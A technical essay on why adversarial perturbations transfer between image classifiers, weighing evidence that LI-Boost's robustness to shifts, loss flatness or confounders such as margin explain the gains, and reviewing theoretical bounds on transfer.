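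It is also unclear whether LI-Boost makes δ smoother. Liu and Wang report no measure of frequency content, although a Fourier transform of the finished perturbations would provide one. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that transforming the image during an attack makes δ less likely to overfit to high-frequency information, but this is an interpretation, and the paper's experiments compare success rates, not frequencies. The paper also describes Mixed-Frequency Inputs, a 2024 attack that combines high-frequency components of images to get steadier gradients. Such inputs need not produce a high-frequency δ, but the attack is a reason to doubt that fine detail is simply noise to remove.

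### What it means for the loss to be flat

The other explanation is that a perturbation transfers better when the surrogate's loss is flat around the adversarial image, x + δ. If the image sits on a narrow peak, a small change to it or to the network can make the loss fall sharply, whereas on a broad plateau the loss should stay high. As in the overfitting account, narrow peaks tend to be peculiar to the surrogate. Zhang and colleagues borrow the idea from research on training, where networks often do better on new data if their loss changes little when their weights change.

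Flatness can refer to the average change in loss or to the worst one. Liu and Wang measured the average over random points near the adversarial image:

$$R_\xi(x + \delta) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\left[\,\left|J(x', y) - J(x + \delta, y)\right|\,\right]$$

Each x' differs from x + δ by random noise of at most ξ per pixel value. They used 20 random points and ξ = 32/255, and a lower R means a flatter loss. Zhang and colleagues define worst-case flatness as the largest fall in loss anywhere within the same distance:

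$$\Psi_0(x + \delta) = \max_{x'}\left[\,J(x + \delta, y) - J(x', y)\,\right]$$

They also define a version based on slopes, which is ξ times the size of the steepest gradient in the neighbourhood.

These definitions can disagree because the effects of random noise mostly cancel out. The loss can barely change under noise and still fall sharply in a few particular directions. One of these is −δ, which leads back to the clean image, at most ε away from x + δ. If ξ is at least as large as ε, the worst-case fall is therefore at least J(x + δ, y) − J(x, y), the full increase in loss from the attack. A successful attack then can't be flat in the worst-case sense, and the more it raises the loss, the less flat it must be.

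Attacks designed to find flat regions avoid this problem because they don't search the neighbourhood thoroughly. Zhang and colleagues, for example, sample points up to 3ε away and take a few short steps from each. The flatness these methods achieve is between the average and the worst case.

Shifted copies of δ also fall within Liu and Wang's neighbourhood. An entry of δ and an entry of its shifted copy can differ by at most 2ε, which is 32/255 at the usual budget, so all images with a shifted δ lie within the distance they sampled. But 20 random points in a space of 150,528 dimensions will almost never resemble a shifted δ. The sampled noise leaves the original perturbation in place, so a low R does not guarantee that δ survives shifts.

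### Attacks that look for flat regions

The 2018 attack built to resist Gaussian noise, an early example, averages the gradient over random points near the image. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* argues that short-distance fluctuations in the surrogate's loss harm transfer, and presents the attack as a remedy. Averaging the gradients is the same as taking the gradient of the average loss, so the attack climbs a smoothed version of the surrogate's loss surface.

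This smoothing differs from TIM's, which averages neighbouring pixels within one gradient and so makes δ smoother. The noise-based attack averages the gradient at the same pixel across many noisy images, which smooths the loss but doesn't require neighbouring entries of δ to agree. LI-Boost does both, since it shifts its gradients and computes them at different images. A blur with matched weights would reproduce the effect of the shifts but not that of using different images.

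Results in the 2018 paper also suggest that transfer depends on more than how similar two networks are. With a multi-step attack, perturbations built on DenseNet-121 fooled a 13-layer VGG network on 58.7% of images, but those built on VGG fooled DenseNet-121 on only 15.9%. Similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't explain this difference by itself. The roughness of the surrogate's loss could, because each direction uses a different surrogate.

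Later attacks optimize for flatness more directly. Reverse Adversarial Perturbation (RAP) first searches for a nearby point where the loss is low, then updates δ to raise the loss there. Penalizing Gradient Norm (PGN) searches for points where the loss is high and its gradient is small. It avoids computing second derivatives by comparing gradients at two nearby points. Another such method is maximin expected flatness, described in a 2026 paper by Qiu and colleagues. Liu and Wang took their average-case measure from that paper.

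The evidence that these attacks transfer better because of flatness is weaker than their success rates suggest. Zhang and colleagues compared several of them, using Inception-v3 as the surrogate and six targets that included ordinary, defended and transformer networks. The average success rate was 39.5% for RAP and 63.3% for PGN. MI-FGSM with no flatness term, but with gradients averaged over 20 random points per step, reached 58.5%. It beat RAP even though RAP ran for 400 iterations instead of ten. PGN also averages gradients over 20 random points per step, so most of its advantage over RAP could come from the averaging.

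### Deceptive flatness

In *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, Zhang and colleagues call flatness deceptive if the loss is level close to the adversarial image but drops sharply a little further away. An attack that only checks for small gradients nearby, as PGN does, can settle on such a spot. An attack that checks for differences in loss can make a similar mistake if it searches too small an area. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these spots make δ overfit to the surrogate.

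Their remedy, the Adversarial Flatness Attack, combines the worst-case fall in loss with the slope-based measure. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, its success rate averaged 91.9% on six ordinary convolutional targets, compared with 87.0% for PGN and 79.0% for RAP. On a vision transformer, the rates were 56.7%, 50.7% and 23.7%, respectively.

It isn't clear that the flatness terms produced these gains. At each random point, the attack computes gradients at four nearby positions, g₀ to g₃. The flatness terms use only the differences g₁ − g₀ and g₃ − g₂, with a total weight of 0.0032 split equally between them. Zhang and colleagues found that this update could start to point in the wrong direction after the seventh step, so they added g₁, g₂ and g₃ at full weight. With their default settings, the result is

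$$0.9984\,g_0 + 1.0016\,g_1 + 0.9984\,g_2 + 1.0016\,g_3$$

This is almost a plain average of the four gradients, because the flatness terms change the weights by less than 0.2%. Some of the positions have slightly lower loss, and raising the loss there may still favour flat regions. But the attack computes 800 gradients over ten steps, compared with 200 for the version of MI-FGSM with random sampling. That version averaged 58.5% on the six mixed targets, and adding the flatness component raised the average to 67.5%. The extra gradients could account for some or all of this gain.

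Zhang and colleagues also didn't measure the flatness of their finished perturbations. They plotted the loss around a few adversarial images along two random directions, and the plateaus looked broader for their attack. Such plots show roughly what the average-case measure shows, and they are poor at detecting deceptive flatness because a sharp drop in some other direction wouldn't appear in them.

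### Does LI-Boost work by finding flatter regions?

Liu and Wang measured flatness numerically. They applied LI-Boost to five attacks and recorded each attack's success rate, local invariance and R before and after. Besides MI-FGSM and BSR, they used BPA, which changes how the surrogate computes gradients, ILA, which targets features in a middle layer, and FPR, which builds its perturbations on a vision transformer. The average success rates include success on the surrogate itself.

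| Attack | Average success (%) | Local invariance | R (lower is flatter) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 35.6 → 47.8 | 0.24 → 0.41 | 0.51 → 0.49 |
| BSR | 83.7 → 91.0 | 0.55 → 0.92 | 2.75 → 2.53 |
| BPA | 69.7 → 76.5 | 0.36 → 0.56 | 2.08 → 1.84 |
| ILA | 32.5 → 44.4 | 0.15 → 0.34 | 2.94 → 2.88 |
| FPR | 56.4 → 64.1 | 0.30 → 0.42 | 2.67 → 2.28 |

LI-Boost lowered R for every attack. Liu and Wang conclude that raising local invariance steers the attack towards flatter regions "and thereby improves transferability". If that is right, flatness causes the perturbations to transfer, and making them robust to shifts is only one way to achieve it. This would weaken the claim that local invariance itself explains transfer.

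However, the changes in R are small and don't match the gains in success very well. R fell by 4% for MI-FGSM and 2% for ILA, yet these two attacks gained the most, about 12 points each. R fell by 15% for FPR, which gained 7.7 points. Weak attacks have more room to improve, which may explain part of the mismatch, but a 2% or 4% drop in R seems too small to account for a 12-point gain unless transfer is extremely sensitive to flatness.

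The link between flatness and success is less clear when comparing different attacks. Before LI-Boost, MI-FGSM was by far the flattest of the five but had the second-lowest success rate, while BSR was much less flat and had the highest. ILA fits the flatness explanation better, as it was both the least flat and the least successful. Ranking the five attacks by local invariance gives the same order as ranking them by success rate.

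Liu and Wang say that R should not be compared across attacks because it measures absolute changes in loss. An attack like BSR drives the loss higher, so the loss has further to fall. Yet their main evidence for a link between local invariance and transfer comes from comparing local invariance across attacks.

The height of the loss affects local invariance as well as R. There is still a reasonable case for treating the measures differently, because local invariance is a proportion between 0 and 1 and means the same thing for every attack, while R depends on the scale of the loss. But suppose a shift removes 60% of the loss for two perturbations. The first perturbation's loss falls from 10 to 4, and the network gives the correct label a probability of only 2%. The second's falls from 2.5 to 1, and the probability is 37%, which is often enough for the network to be right again. The first looks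 less flat, because its loss fell by 6 instead of 1.5, but more locally invariant, even though the two are equally sensitive to the shift in relative terms.

Strong attacks therefore tend to score badly on flatness and well on local invariance, whatever their real sensitivity, which biases the comparison across attacks against flatness and towards local invariance. If the height of the loss is a reason to reject one comparison, it is also a reason to be cautious about the other. Dividing R by the loss at x + δ, or measuring local invariance among perturbations with similar losses, would give a better comparison.

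The same problem could affect the comparison within each attack. LI-Boost maximises the loss on shifted copies instead of at x + δ, so its loss at x + δ may end up lower than the original attack's. R could then fall just because the loss had less room to drop. If LI-Boost raised the loss at x + δ, the fall in R would be more impressive than it looks. Liu and Wang don't report these losses, so we can't tell from the table which happened.

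The results for PGN provide a less direct test. If LI-Boost helps by finding flatter regions, it should add little to PGN, which already searches for them. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, LI-Boost raised MI-FGSM's average on the eight other networks by 13.4 points but PGN's by only 3.0, from 78.0% to 81.0%. PGN still had room to improve, since LI-Boost raised BSR by 8.1 points from a higher start, 81.9%. With the other eight surrogates, LI-Boost added between 0.2 and 5.5 points to PGN, except with Inception-v3, where it added 9.9.

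This is better evidence for the flatness explanation than the small changes in R, but PGN differs from MI-FGSM in more than its search for flat regions. It also averages gradients over 20 random points at every step, so LI-Boost may add little because PGN already gets most of the benefit of averaging. Averaging can't be the whole explanation either, because VMI-FGSM also uses gradients from 20 random neighbours, yet it gained 13.3 points from LI-Boost with ResNet-50, almost as much as plain MI-FGSM. However, VMI-FGSM samples points up to 1.5ε away and PGN up to 3ε, so the overlap with LI-Boost may depend on how far from x + δ an attack samples.

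## Correlation or cause

In Liu and Wang's results, attacks whose perturbations survive more shifts tend to transfer better, and adding LI-Boost to an attack raises both this local invariance and transfer. Both patterns could appear even if surviving shifts had no effect on transfer.

### Three ways to get the same correlation

The simplest causal explanation is that robustness causes transfer. A perturbation δ that works at many positions can't depend on the surrogate's exact response at each pixel, so it fools other networks too. If so, any method that raises local invariance should also raise transfer, and methods that raise invariance by similar amounts should produce similar gains in transfer.

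A confounder could also produce the correlation. If a third property makes some perturbations both stay effective when the image is shifted and fool other networks, attacks with more of this property will score higher on both measures. In that case, making perturbations more robust to shifts while holding the property fixed would not improve transfer.

The remaining possibility is that LI-Boost improves transfer through another mediator, such as flatness, and raises local invariance as a by-product. LI-Boost would still be a useful attack, but raising local invariance in a way that left the mediator unchanged would not improve transfer. A method that changed the mediator directly would work as well as LI-Boost, even if its perturbations failed under shifts.

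A mixture of these explanations is probably more likely than any one alone. Robustness might account for a third of LI-Boost's gain, for example, and smoother patterns for the rest. Robustness might also improve transfer by increasing flatness, as Liu and Wang suggest, which would still make it a real cause. That is hard to distinguish from flatness causing both robustness and transfer, since LI-Boost raises all three either way.

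### Margin as a confounder

The most obvious confounder is the surrogate's margin, meaning how far past the decision boundary δ pushes the image. If z_j is the network's score for label j before it converts scores into probabilities, the margin is

$$m(x+\delta) = \max_{j \neq y} z_j(x+\delta) - z_y(x+\delta)$$

The margin is positive when a model scores the best wrong label above the correct one. Suppose the clean image has a margin of −5 on the surrogate. Perturbation A raises it by 15, to 10, and perturbation B raises it by 8, to 3, so both fool the surrogate. Now suppose that a small shift leaves each perturbation with 40% of its effect, and that each also has 40% of its effect on another network with the same clean margin. In both cases, the margin is +1 with A and −1.8 with B. A therefore survives the shift and transfers, while B does neither, even though the shift weakens both by the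 same proportion.

White-box success is a poor substitute for margin because it only shows whether the margin is positive. In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, the gradient-based attack GRA fools ResNet-50 about as often as I-FGSM does (97.5%), but it fools Inception-v3 on 81.9% of images, compared with 17.7% for I-FGSM. Attacks with similar white-box success can therefore still differ widely in margin, or in anything else that affects transfer.

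LI-Boost may itself raise the margin. It often raised an attack's success on the surrogate a lot when there was room to improve. White-box success rose from 89.2% to 99.2% for Linbp, which simplifies how gradients flow back through the network, and from 77.8% to 89.6% for FIA, which disrupts features in a middle layer. Both attacks gained about 15 points on seven other networks. SGM, which favours gradients from a network's skip connections, gained almost 20 points on those networks, though its white-box success rose only from 99.5% to 100%. Its margins may have grown too, since a success rate already near 100% can barely rise even when margins do.

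Some evidence suggests that margin is not the whole explanation. Liu and Wang also trained δ against the single worst shift instead of an average over shifts, which gave better transfer than plain MI-FGSM but lower white-box success. This is hard to explain if transfer depends only on how strongly δ pushes the surrogate.

### Changing the attack compared with adding LI-Boost

Liu and Wang don't test for confounding, but their tables allow a rough test. If only local invariance mattered, raising it by 0.1 should bring the same gain in transferability whether the rise came from switching to a better attack or from adding LI-Boost to the old one. If there is a confounder, switching attacks should bring a larger gain, because a better attack also has more of the confounder.

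The averages that Liu and Wang publish beside local invariance include the surrogate, which has to be excluded because fooling it isn't transfer. For MI-FGSM, the average over all nine networks is 35.6% and the rate on the surrogate, ResNet-50, is 94.9%, so the average over the other eight is (9 × 35.6 − 94.9)/8, or 28.2%. The table gives this corrected average for all four attacks built on ResNet-50. Its transfer averages and last three columns are calculated here from Liu and Wang's results.

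| Attack | Local invariance | Transfer (%) | Points per unit | Log-odds per unit | Transfer predicted from the comparison across attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 0.24 → 0.41 | 28.2 → 41.6 | 79 | 3.5 | 57 |
| ILA | 0.15 → 0.34 | 25.3 → 38.3 | 68 | 3.2 | 57 |
| BPA | 0.36 → 0.56 | 67.2 → 74.4 | 36 | 1.8 | 89 |
| BSR | 0.55 → 0.92 | 81.9 → 90.0 | 22 | 1.9 | 98 |

A straight line fitted to the four attacks without LI-Boost rises by about 15.5 points of transfer for each 0.1 increase in local invariance. When LI-Boost produces the increase, transfer rises by between 22 and 79 points per 0.1. At the 79-point rate, BSR would gain 57 points, which is impossible because it starts at 81.9%.

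The comparison is therefore unfair to strong attacks. Log-odds account for the ceiling by replacing a success rate p with ln(p/(1 − p)), so that equal steps are smaller in percentage terms near 100%. One unit takes a rate from 50% to 73%, or from 90% to 96%. On this scale, the slope across attacks is about 7.1, and the slopes within attacks are between 1.8 and 3.5. The last column of the table uses the slope of 7.1 to predict the result of each attack's rise in local invariance. Every prediction is too high, by 8 to 19 points.

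Confounding would produce this pattern. Taken at face value, a quarter to a half of the association across attacks remains when LI-Boost raises local invariance within one attack, and the rest comes from other differences between attacks. For example, BSR rearranges parts of the image, which could improve transfer for reasons unrelated to shifts.

Even the smaller slopes may be biased estimates of how much robustness affects transfer. They are too high if LI-Boost also helps by making the loss flatter, but they could be too low if it has side effects that hurt transfer, such as using part of the perturbation budget on shifts that never occur in the target networks' inputs.

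Four points are very few for estimating a slope. If the four attacks were a random sample, the usual 95% interval would run from about 3 to 308 points, or from about 1 to 13 in log-odds, and include every slope in the table. But they aren't a random sample, since Liu and Wang chose them to represent different kinds of attack. The gap between the slopes is suggestive, but chance could easily produce it.

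An earlier version of Liu and Wang's paper gives BPA's local invariance as 0.70, rising to 0.88 with LI-Boost, while the later version gives 0.36 and 0.56. The success rates are nearly the same in both versions, and so are the local-invariance values for MI-FGSM and ILA. With the earlier BPA values, the slope across attacks falls to about 98 points, or 4.3 in log-odds. Switching attacks still looks more effective than adding LI-Boost, but by much less.

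### Similar robustness, different transfer

MI-FGSM with LI-Boost has higher local invariance than plain BPA (0.41 against 0.36), but a much lower average success rate on the nine networks (47.8% against 69.7%). Excluding the surrogate from the average, the rates are 41.6% and 67.2%. ILA with LI-Boost is closer to plain BPA in local invariance, at 0.34, but transfers at only 38.3%.

No curve that rises with local invariance can fit both boosted MI-FGSM and plain BPA, so something else must account for the difference of almost 26 points between them. This counts against the strongest version of the hypothesis but does not affect the weaker claim that raising robustness helps.

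This mismatch disappears with the earlier BPA value, but the earlier version contains another one that doesn't involve BPA. DIM, the attack that resizes and pads the image, has a local invariance of 0.31 and an average transfer rate of 45.4% on seven other networks. MI-FGSM with LI-Boost has a local invariance of 0.41 and averages 41.6% on the same networks. The difference is only about four points, but if local invariance alone explained transfer, LI-Boost would have the higher rate. Compared with plain MI-FGSM, DIM raised local invariance by 0.07 and transfer by 17 points, while LI-Boost raised local invariance by 0.17 and transfer by 13 points.

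Robustness could still explain transfer, because an average can hide differences between images. An attack has a local invariance of 0.4 if every perturbation survives 40% of shifts, but also if 40% of perturbations survive every shift and the rest survive none. If only very robust perturbations transfer, these two attacks could have quite different transfer rates. Measuring local invariance for each image would show whether this explains the difference between BPA and MI-FGSM.

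### More gradients or better gradients

LI-Boost computes 30 times as many gradients per step as MI-FGSM. To control for this, Liu and Wang ran MI-FGSM for 300 steps, which used as many gradients as ten steps of LI-Boost. The extra steps brought no real improvement on the other networks, and on Inception-v3 MI-FGSM ended at 30.4%, compared with 45.3% for LI-Boost. Liu and Wang conclude that the gains come from "the local invariance objective itself rather than additional gradient computational costs".

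The experiment supports only the second half of that sentence. Its control rules out the number of gradients as the cause, but not the averaging. MI-FGSM takes a step after every gradient, while LI-Boost averages 30 gradients before each step. Averaging over any set of nearby images, shifted or not, could help because it cancels features of the gradient that appear at only one of them.

VMI-FGSM shows how large that benefit can be. It uses no shifts and corrects its direction with the average gradient at 20 random neighbours. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it averages 49.3% on the eight other networks, compared with 41.6% for MI-FGSM with LI-Boost. It also computes fewer gradients, about 210 instead of 300.

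Averaging over random noise can therefore improve transfer more than averaging over shifts. Whether this counts against the hypothesis depends on VMI-FGSM's local invariance, which is missing from Liu and Wang's list of values with and without LI-Boost. If that value is well above 0.41, noise may be another way of producing robust perturbations. If it is nearer 0.24, most of VMI-FGSM's advantage comes from something other than robustness to shifts.

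Noise can't replace shifts entirely, since LI-Boost still improves VMI-FGSM. The worst-shift experiment also suggests that averaging isn't the only reason shifts help, because that attack follows the gradient from one shifted copy and still transfers better than MI-FGSM.

Liu and Wang found that LI-Boost helped more when the attack used four convolutional surrogates than when it used one. If LI-Boost worked by preventing overfitting to a single network, it should have helped less, because attacking several networks at once already reduces that overfitting. On four vision transformers, MI-FGSM averaged 19.9% with ResNet-50 alone and 57.0% with all four surrogates. LI-Boost added 12.4 points with one surrogate and 17.1 with four, and the gain is also slightly larger in log-odds. LI-Boost and extra surrogates therefore seem to do different things. However, the four surrogates may share weaknesses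 typical of convolutional networks, and LI-Boost may reduce the attack's dependence on those.

### Studies that controlled or changed something else

Research on other possible mediators of transfer has used some of the designs that would help here. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (first posted in 2024), Qiu and colleagues compared the flatness of adversarial images with their transfer, using only images that fooled the surrogate. They report a very strong rank correlation on two surrogates. The restriction excludes perturbations that fail on the surrogate and also don't transfer, but the remaining images can still lie anywhere from barely past the decision boundary to far beyond it, so flatness could still be a proxy for something else, such as that distance.

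An intervention gives better evidence than a correlation. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) describes an attack on several surrogates with a penalty for sharp regions of the loss. The attack did better with the penalty than without it. The penalty intervenes on flatness as LI-Boost intervenes on local invariance, and the evidence has the same weakness, since a penalty meant to change flatness may also change other properties of δ. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2023), who introduced PGN in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima*, regard the benefit of flatness as experimentally verified but acknowledge that it lacks a theoretical analysis.

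The most instructive experiments change the surrogate, the model used to craft the perturbations, instead of the perturbations themselves. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) studied adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist adversarial perturbations by training it on them. A network trained against very small perturbations is a better surrogate than an ordinary one, but the advantage shrinks and then reverses as the training perturbations grow.

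Zhang, Hu and colleagues explain changes in transfer with two properties. Smoothness is how little the surrogate's gradient changes between nearby images, and gradient similarity is how closely the surrogate's gradient points in the same direction as the target's. They trained surrogates at a range of strengths, with three random seeds each, and measured both properties. As strength increased, smoothness improved quickly at first, then levelled off, while gradient similarity kept falling. Transfer rose while smoothness was improving quickly and fell once the loss of similarity outweighed the gain in smoothness.

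Under weak adversarial training, smoother surrogates transfer better, but smoothness alone isn't enough to improve transfer. Label smoothing, which trains a network towards slightly uncertain answers, made surrogates smoother on both image collections in the study. Yet on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos, it cut the attack's success rate against a ResNet-50 target from 54.3% to 33.4% at a budget of 4/255. Penalising large input gradients produced smoother surrogates than sharpness-aware minimisation did, but at that budget sharpness-aware minimisation led to more successful attacks on all four targets.

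The study doesn't test Liu and Wang's hypothesis, because it varies the networks and not the robustness of δ. Its central claim is also about correlation, since Zhang, Hu and colleagues conjecture that the trade-off between smoothness and similarity is strongly correlated with transfer. But the study shows why researchers should vary a property over a wide range and by several unrelated methods. LI-Boost is one method, so its success doesn't show whether local invariance would still help if something else produced it.

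### Replacing the shifts with a placebo

A placebo control for LI-Boost would be an attack that keeps the averaging, the computation and as many side effects as possible, but doesn't train δ to survive shifts. Several such controls are possible because LI-Boost both uses gradients from different images and moves those gradients before averaging them.

| Version | Gradients from different images | Gradients moved before averaging | Trains δ on real shifts |
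|---|---|---|---|
| LI-Boost | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Matched blur | No | Yes | No |
| Matched noise | Yes | No | No |
| Local permutation | Yes | Yes | No |

A fair test of smoothing is the matched blur, which blurs a single gradient with LI-Boost's own shift weights. LI-Boost never draws a shift of zero, so this kernel gives no weight to a pixel's own gradient. TIM doesn't provide this test because its Gaussian kernel gives that gradient the most weight. If the matched blur reproduced LI-Boost's gain, smoothing would be enough to explain it.

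Replacing the shifts with random noise of the same size would test the benefit of averaging. VMI-FGSM does this imperfectly, because its noise has a different size and it combines gradients differently. A closer test would randomly scramble the entries of the difference between δ and a shifted copy of δ, then add the result to δ. Each noisy copy would be as far from x + δ as a shifted copy is, but the added noise would have no spatial structure.

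The local permutation is the placebo closest to LI-Boost. It moves each entry of δ by up to six pixels, with the same probabilities as LI-Boost, but moves neighbouring entries independently. Moving the gradients back then blurs them about as much as LI-Boost does, so the only difference is that the pattern no longer moves as a whole. A permutation across the full image would be a much worse control, because averaging gradients from unrelated parts of the image would itself weaken the attack.

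Each version should be measured for local invariance as well as transfer, because the permutation might raise local invariance too, since a smooth pattern can survive both scrambling and shifting. The strongest evidence against the robustness explanation would be a placebo that matches LI-Boost's transfer while its perturbations still fail under shifts. If every placebo transferred much less well than LI-Boost, the case that robustness to shifts explains transfer would be much stronger than it is now.

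### Comparing matched perturbations

Another approach is to build many perturbations for the same image, pair those with similar margins but different local invariance, and test which one in each pair fools more target models. Using the same image matters because some images are close to a decision boundary in every network, and almost any perturbation of them will look both robust and transferable.

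The pairs should also match on frequency content and flatness. Matching on flatness alone could be misleading because weak perturbations tend to look flat. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) similarly argues that attacks need to find regions where the loss is both flat and high.

However, matching can hide a real effect. If robustness improves transfer by moving δ to a flatter region, pairs matched on flatness will show no benefit from robustness. A sensible order is to match on margin first, then add frequency content, then flatness. If the benefit vanished only at the last step, that would point to flatness, either as a confounder or as the means by which robustness improves transfer.

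Mediation analysis tries to measure how much of LI-Boost's effect passes through local invariance. Let B be 1 if the attack uses LI-Boost and 0 otherwise, L the local invariance of one perturbation, and T the percentage of target networks that it fools. The simplest version fits two equations:

$$L = a_0 + aB, \qquad T = c_0 + cB + bL$$

Here a is LI-Boost's effect on local invariance, b is the gain in transfer per unit of local invariance when B stays fixed, and c is LI-Boost's effect on transfer by other routes. The gain that comes through local invariance is a × b. For MI-FGSM, a is 0.17 and the total gain is 13.4 points, so b would have to be about 79 for local invariance to explain the whole gain. If b were 20 when measured across perturbations from the same attack on the same image, local invariance would explain about a quarter of the gain.

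An experimenter can randomly assign LI-Boost to perturbations, but can't randomise local invariance itself. The estimate of b could therefore still reflect the margin or some other confounder, so the equations would need to include those properties too. The analysis is most useful after the placebo tests, once it is clearer which confounders matter.

### Building counterexamples

An attacker who has access to a second network could search for perturbations that are robust but don't transfer. The attack would reward δ for fooling the surrogate under every small shift and penalise it for fooling the second network. It would almost certainly have some success, because it optimises for such perturbations directly, so the important measure is how robust they remain. If δ could reach a local invariance of 0.9 without affecting the second network or others that played no part in the attack, robustness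 would not be sufficient for transfer. If these perturbations kept fooling other networks despite the penalty, the two properties would be hard to separate, as expected if the link were causal.

The reverse case is a perturbation that transfers widely but fails when shifted. The attack with four surrogates is a good candidate, because it raised transfer to the vision transformers by 37 points without using any shifts. Measuring its local invariance on ResNet-50 would require no new attack, only 169 forward passes per image (one for each shift of up to six pixels in each direction). A value close to MI-FGSM's 0.24 would mean that transfer can improve greatly while robustness to shifts hardly changes. A much higher value would support the hypothesis, since an attack designed only to fool several networks would also have produced robust perturbations.

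## What existing theory proves about transfer

Experiments like these could show that robustness to shifts improves transfer, but not why. Several mathematical results address why perturbations transfer at all, relating transfer to how often two networks agree, how closely their gradients align, how flat the loss is, and how many surrogates the attacker uses.

### Shared perturbations exist

The most general result comes from Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, and it covers any pair of classifiers, f and h. It assumes that images come from a generator g, which turns a list z of d random numbers into an image g(z). The numbers are independent and follow the standard normal distribution. The generator must also be smooth, so that a small change in z causes only a small change in the image:

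$$\lVert g(z) - g(z') \rVert \le \omega\left(\lVert z - z' \rVert\right)$$

Here ω is an increasing function. In the simplest case, ω(t) = Lt, so the image changes by at most L times the change in z.

Suppose f and h disagree on at most a share ρ of the generated images, and that f gives no label to more than a share ½ − ρ of them. Then, for a randomly generated image x,

$$\Pr\left(\exists v : \lVert v \rVert \le \eta,\; f(x+v) \ne f(x),\; h(x+v) \ne h(x)\right) \;\ge\; 1 - \sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{2}}\, e^{-\omega^{-1}(\eta)^2/2} - 2\rho$$

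Most images have a perturbation v of length at most η that changes the labels of both classifiers. If ω(t) = Lt, η = 2L and the classifiers disagree on 5% of images, this holds for at least 73% of images.

The proof relies on the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a property of the normal distribution. If a set contains at least half of the distribution, at least 97.7% of the distribution lies within a distance of 2 of that set, however large d is. A typical z is about √d from the origin, so a distance of 2 is relatively short when d is large.

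Because label shares are limited, the set of lists z whose images neither classifier labels "dog" contains at least half of the distribution. Most dog images therefore come from a z close to some z′ in this set. Adding the perturbation v = g(z′) − g(z) to such an image changes both classifiers' labels, and v is small because g is smooth. The 2ρ accounts for images on which the classifiers disagree.

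The perturbed image g(z′) is one the generator could have produced anyway, and both classifiers may label it correctly, so these perturbations need not be adversarial in the usual sense. The proof never uses the correct labels, so it applies to human vision too. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if people are robust to small changes in images, natural images can't come from a very smooth generator with a very large d.

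The guaranteed perturbations are also much larger than those that attacks find. On CIFAR-10, the version of the theorem for a single classifier guarantees that a quarter of images have a label-changing perturbation no longer than 10% of the image's length as a vector. Fawzi and colleagues found that about 0.02%, or 500 times less, was enough for ordinary networks.

Even if the theorem were tight, it wouldn't show that a gradient attack finds the shared perturbations. The proof uses both classifiers to choose v, whereas an attacker has access only to the surrogate. An image can have some perturbations that fool both networks and others that fool only the surrogate, and the theorem doesn't distinguish the two kinds. Its guarantee is also the same for every attack, so it can't explain why BSR transfers so much better than I-FGSM.

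### When the gradients line up

To explain differences between attacks, a theory has to include the perturbation that the attack actually builds. Write J_f for the surrogate's loss and J_h for the target's. If the target's loss is nearly linear around x, then

$$J_h(x+\delta, y) - J_h(x, y) \approx \nabla J_h(x, y) \cdot \delta$$

The gain on the target is the inner product of its gradient with δ. With FGSM, an entry of δ raises the target's loss where the surrogate's and target's gradients have the same sign, and lowers it where they differ. Let q be the share of the target's total absolute gradient that lies in entries where the signs agree. The gain is then

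$$\varepsilon\,(2q - 1) \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial J_h}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

At q = 1 the perturbation works as well as one built on the target, and at q = 0.5 it has no effect. At q = 0.55 it has a tenth of the full effect, which may be enough because the sum runs over 150,528 entries.

If the attacker instead limits the Euclidean length of δ to r and moves along the surrogate's gradient, the gain is r‖∇J_h‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two gradients. Even a cosine of 0.05 is about 19 times the typical size for two random directions in a space with this many dimensions.

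This formula may also explain part of the asymmetry in transfer between DenseNet and VGG in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*. The cosine is the same in both directions, but a perturbation raises the loss more when the target's gradient is larger.

The linear approximation is poor at a budget of 16/255, though. For a differentiable loss, the exact gain adds up the inner products along the straight path from x to x + δ:

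$$J_h(x+\delta, y) - J_h(x, y) = \int_0^1 \nabla J_h(x + t\delta, y) \cdot \delta \; dt$$

Two models' gradients that align at the clean image may point in quite different directions farther from it. To extend the argument to larger perturbations, we therefore need a limit on how quickly the gradients change.

### Adding smoothness

*TRS* (2021) combines gradient similarity with a limit on how fast the gradient changes. A network is β-smooth if the gradients of its loss at any two images differ by at most β times the distance between the images. Its loss at x + δ then differs from the linear estimate based on the gradient at x by at most βr²/2, where r is the largest allowed length of δ.

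Smoothness matters because it rules out sharp zigzags in a network's decision boundary. Without it, two networks can have perpendicular gradients and still share weaknesses. Their boundaries can zigzag along almost the same line, one rising where the other falls, so that they are perpendicular almost everywhere but close enough that a perturbation which crosses one usually crosses the other.

The main theorems in *TRS* are about targeted attacks, which succeed only if both networks give a chosen wrong label t. Let s_min and s_max be the lowest and highest cosines between the two networks' gradients over all images and labels. For an attack that always fools the surrogate, and networks that make no mistakes on clean images, the lower bound on transfer simplifies to

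$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \;\ge\; \frac{c_h - c_f - r\sqrt{2 - 2s_{\min}}}{c_h + r}$$

The constants are

$$c_f = \max_x \frac{m_f(x) - J_f(x,t) + \beta r^2/2}{\lVert \nabla J_f(x,t) \rVert}, \qquad c_h = \min_x \frac{m_h(x) - J_h(x,t) - \beta r^2/2}{\lVert \nabla J_h(x,t) \rVert}$$

where m is the network's loss at x + δ for whichever label it gives there. The proof estimates how far δ moves along the surrogate's gradient, uses the cosine to estimate how far it moves along the target's, and applies Markov's inequality to limit how often the attack fails on the target. *TRS* takes the result to show that more similar gradients guarantee more transfer.

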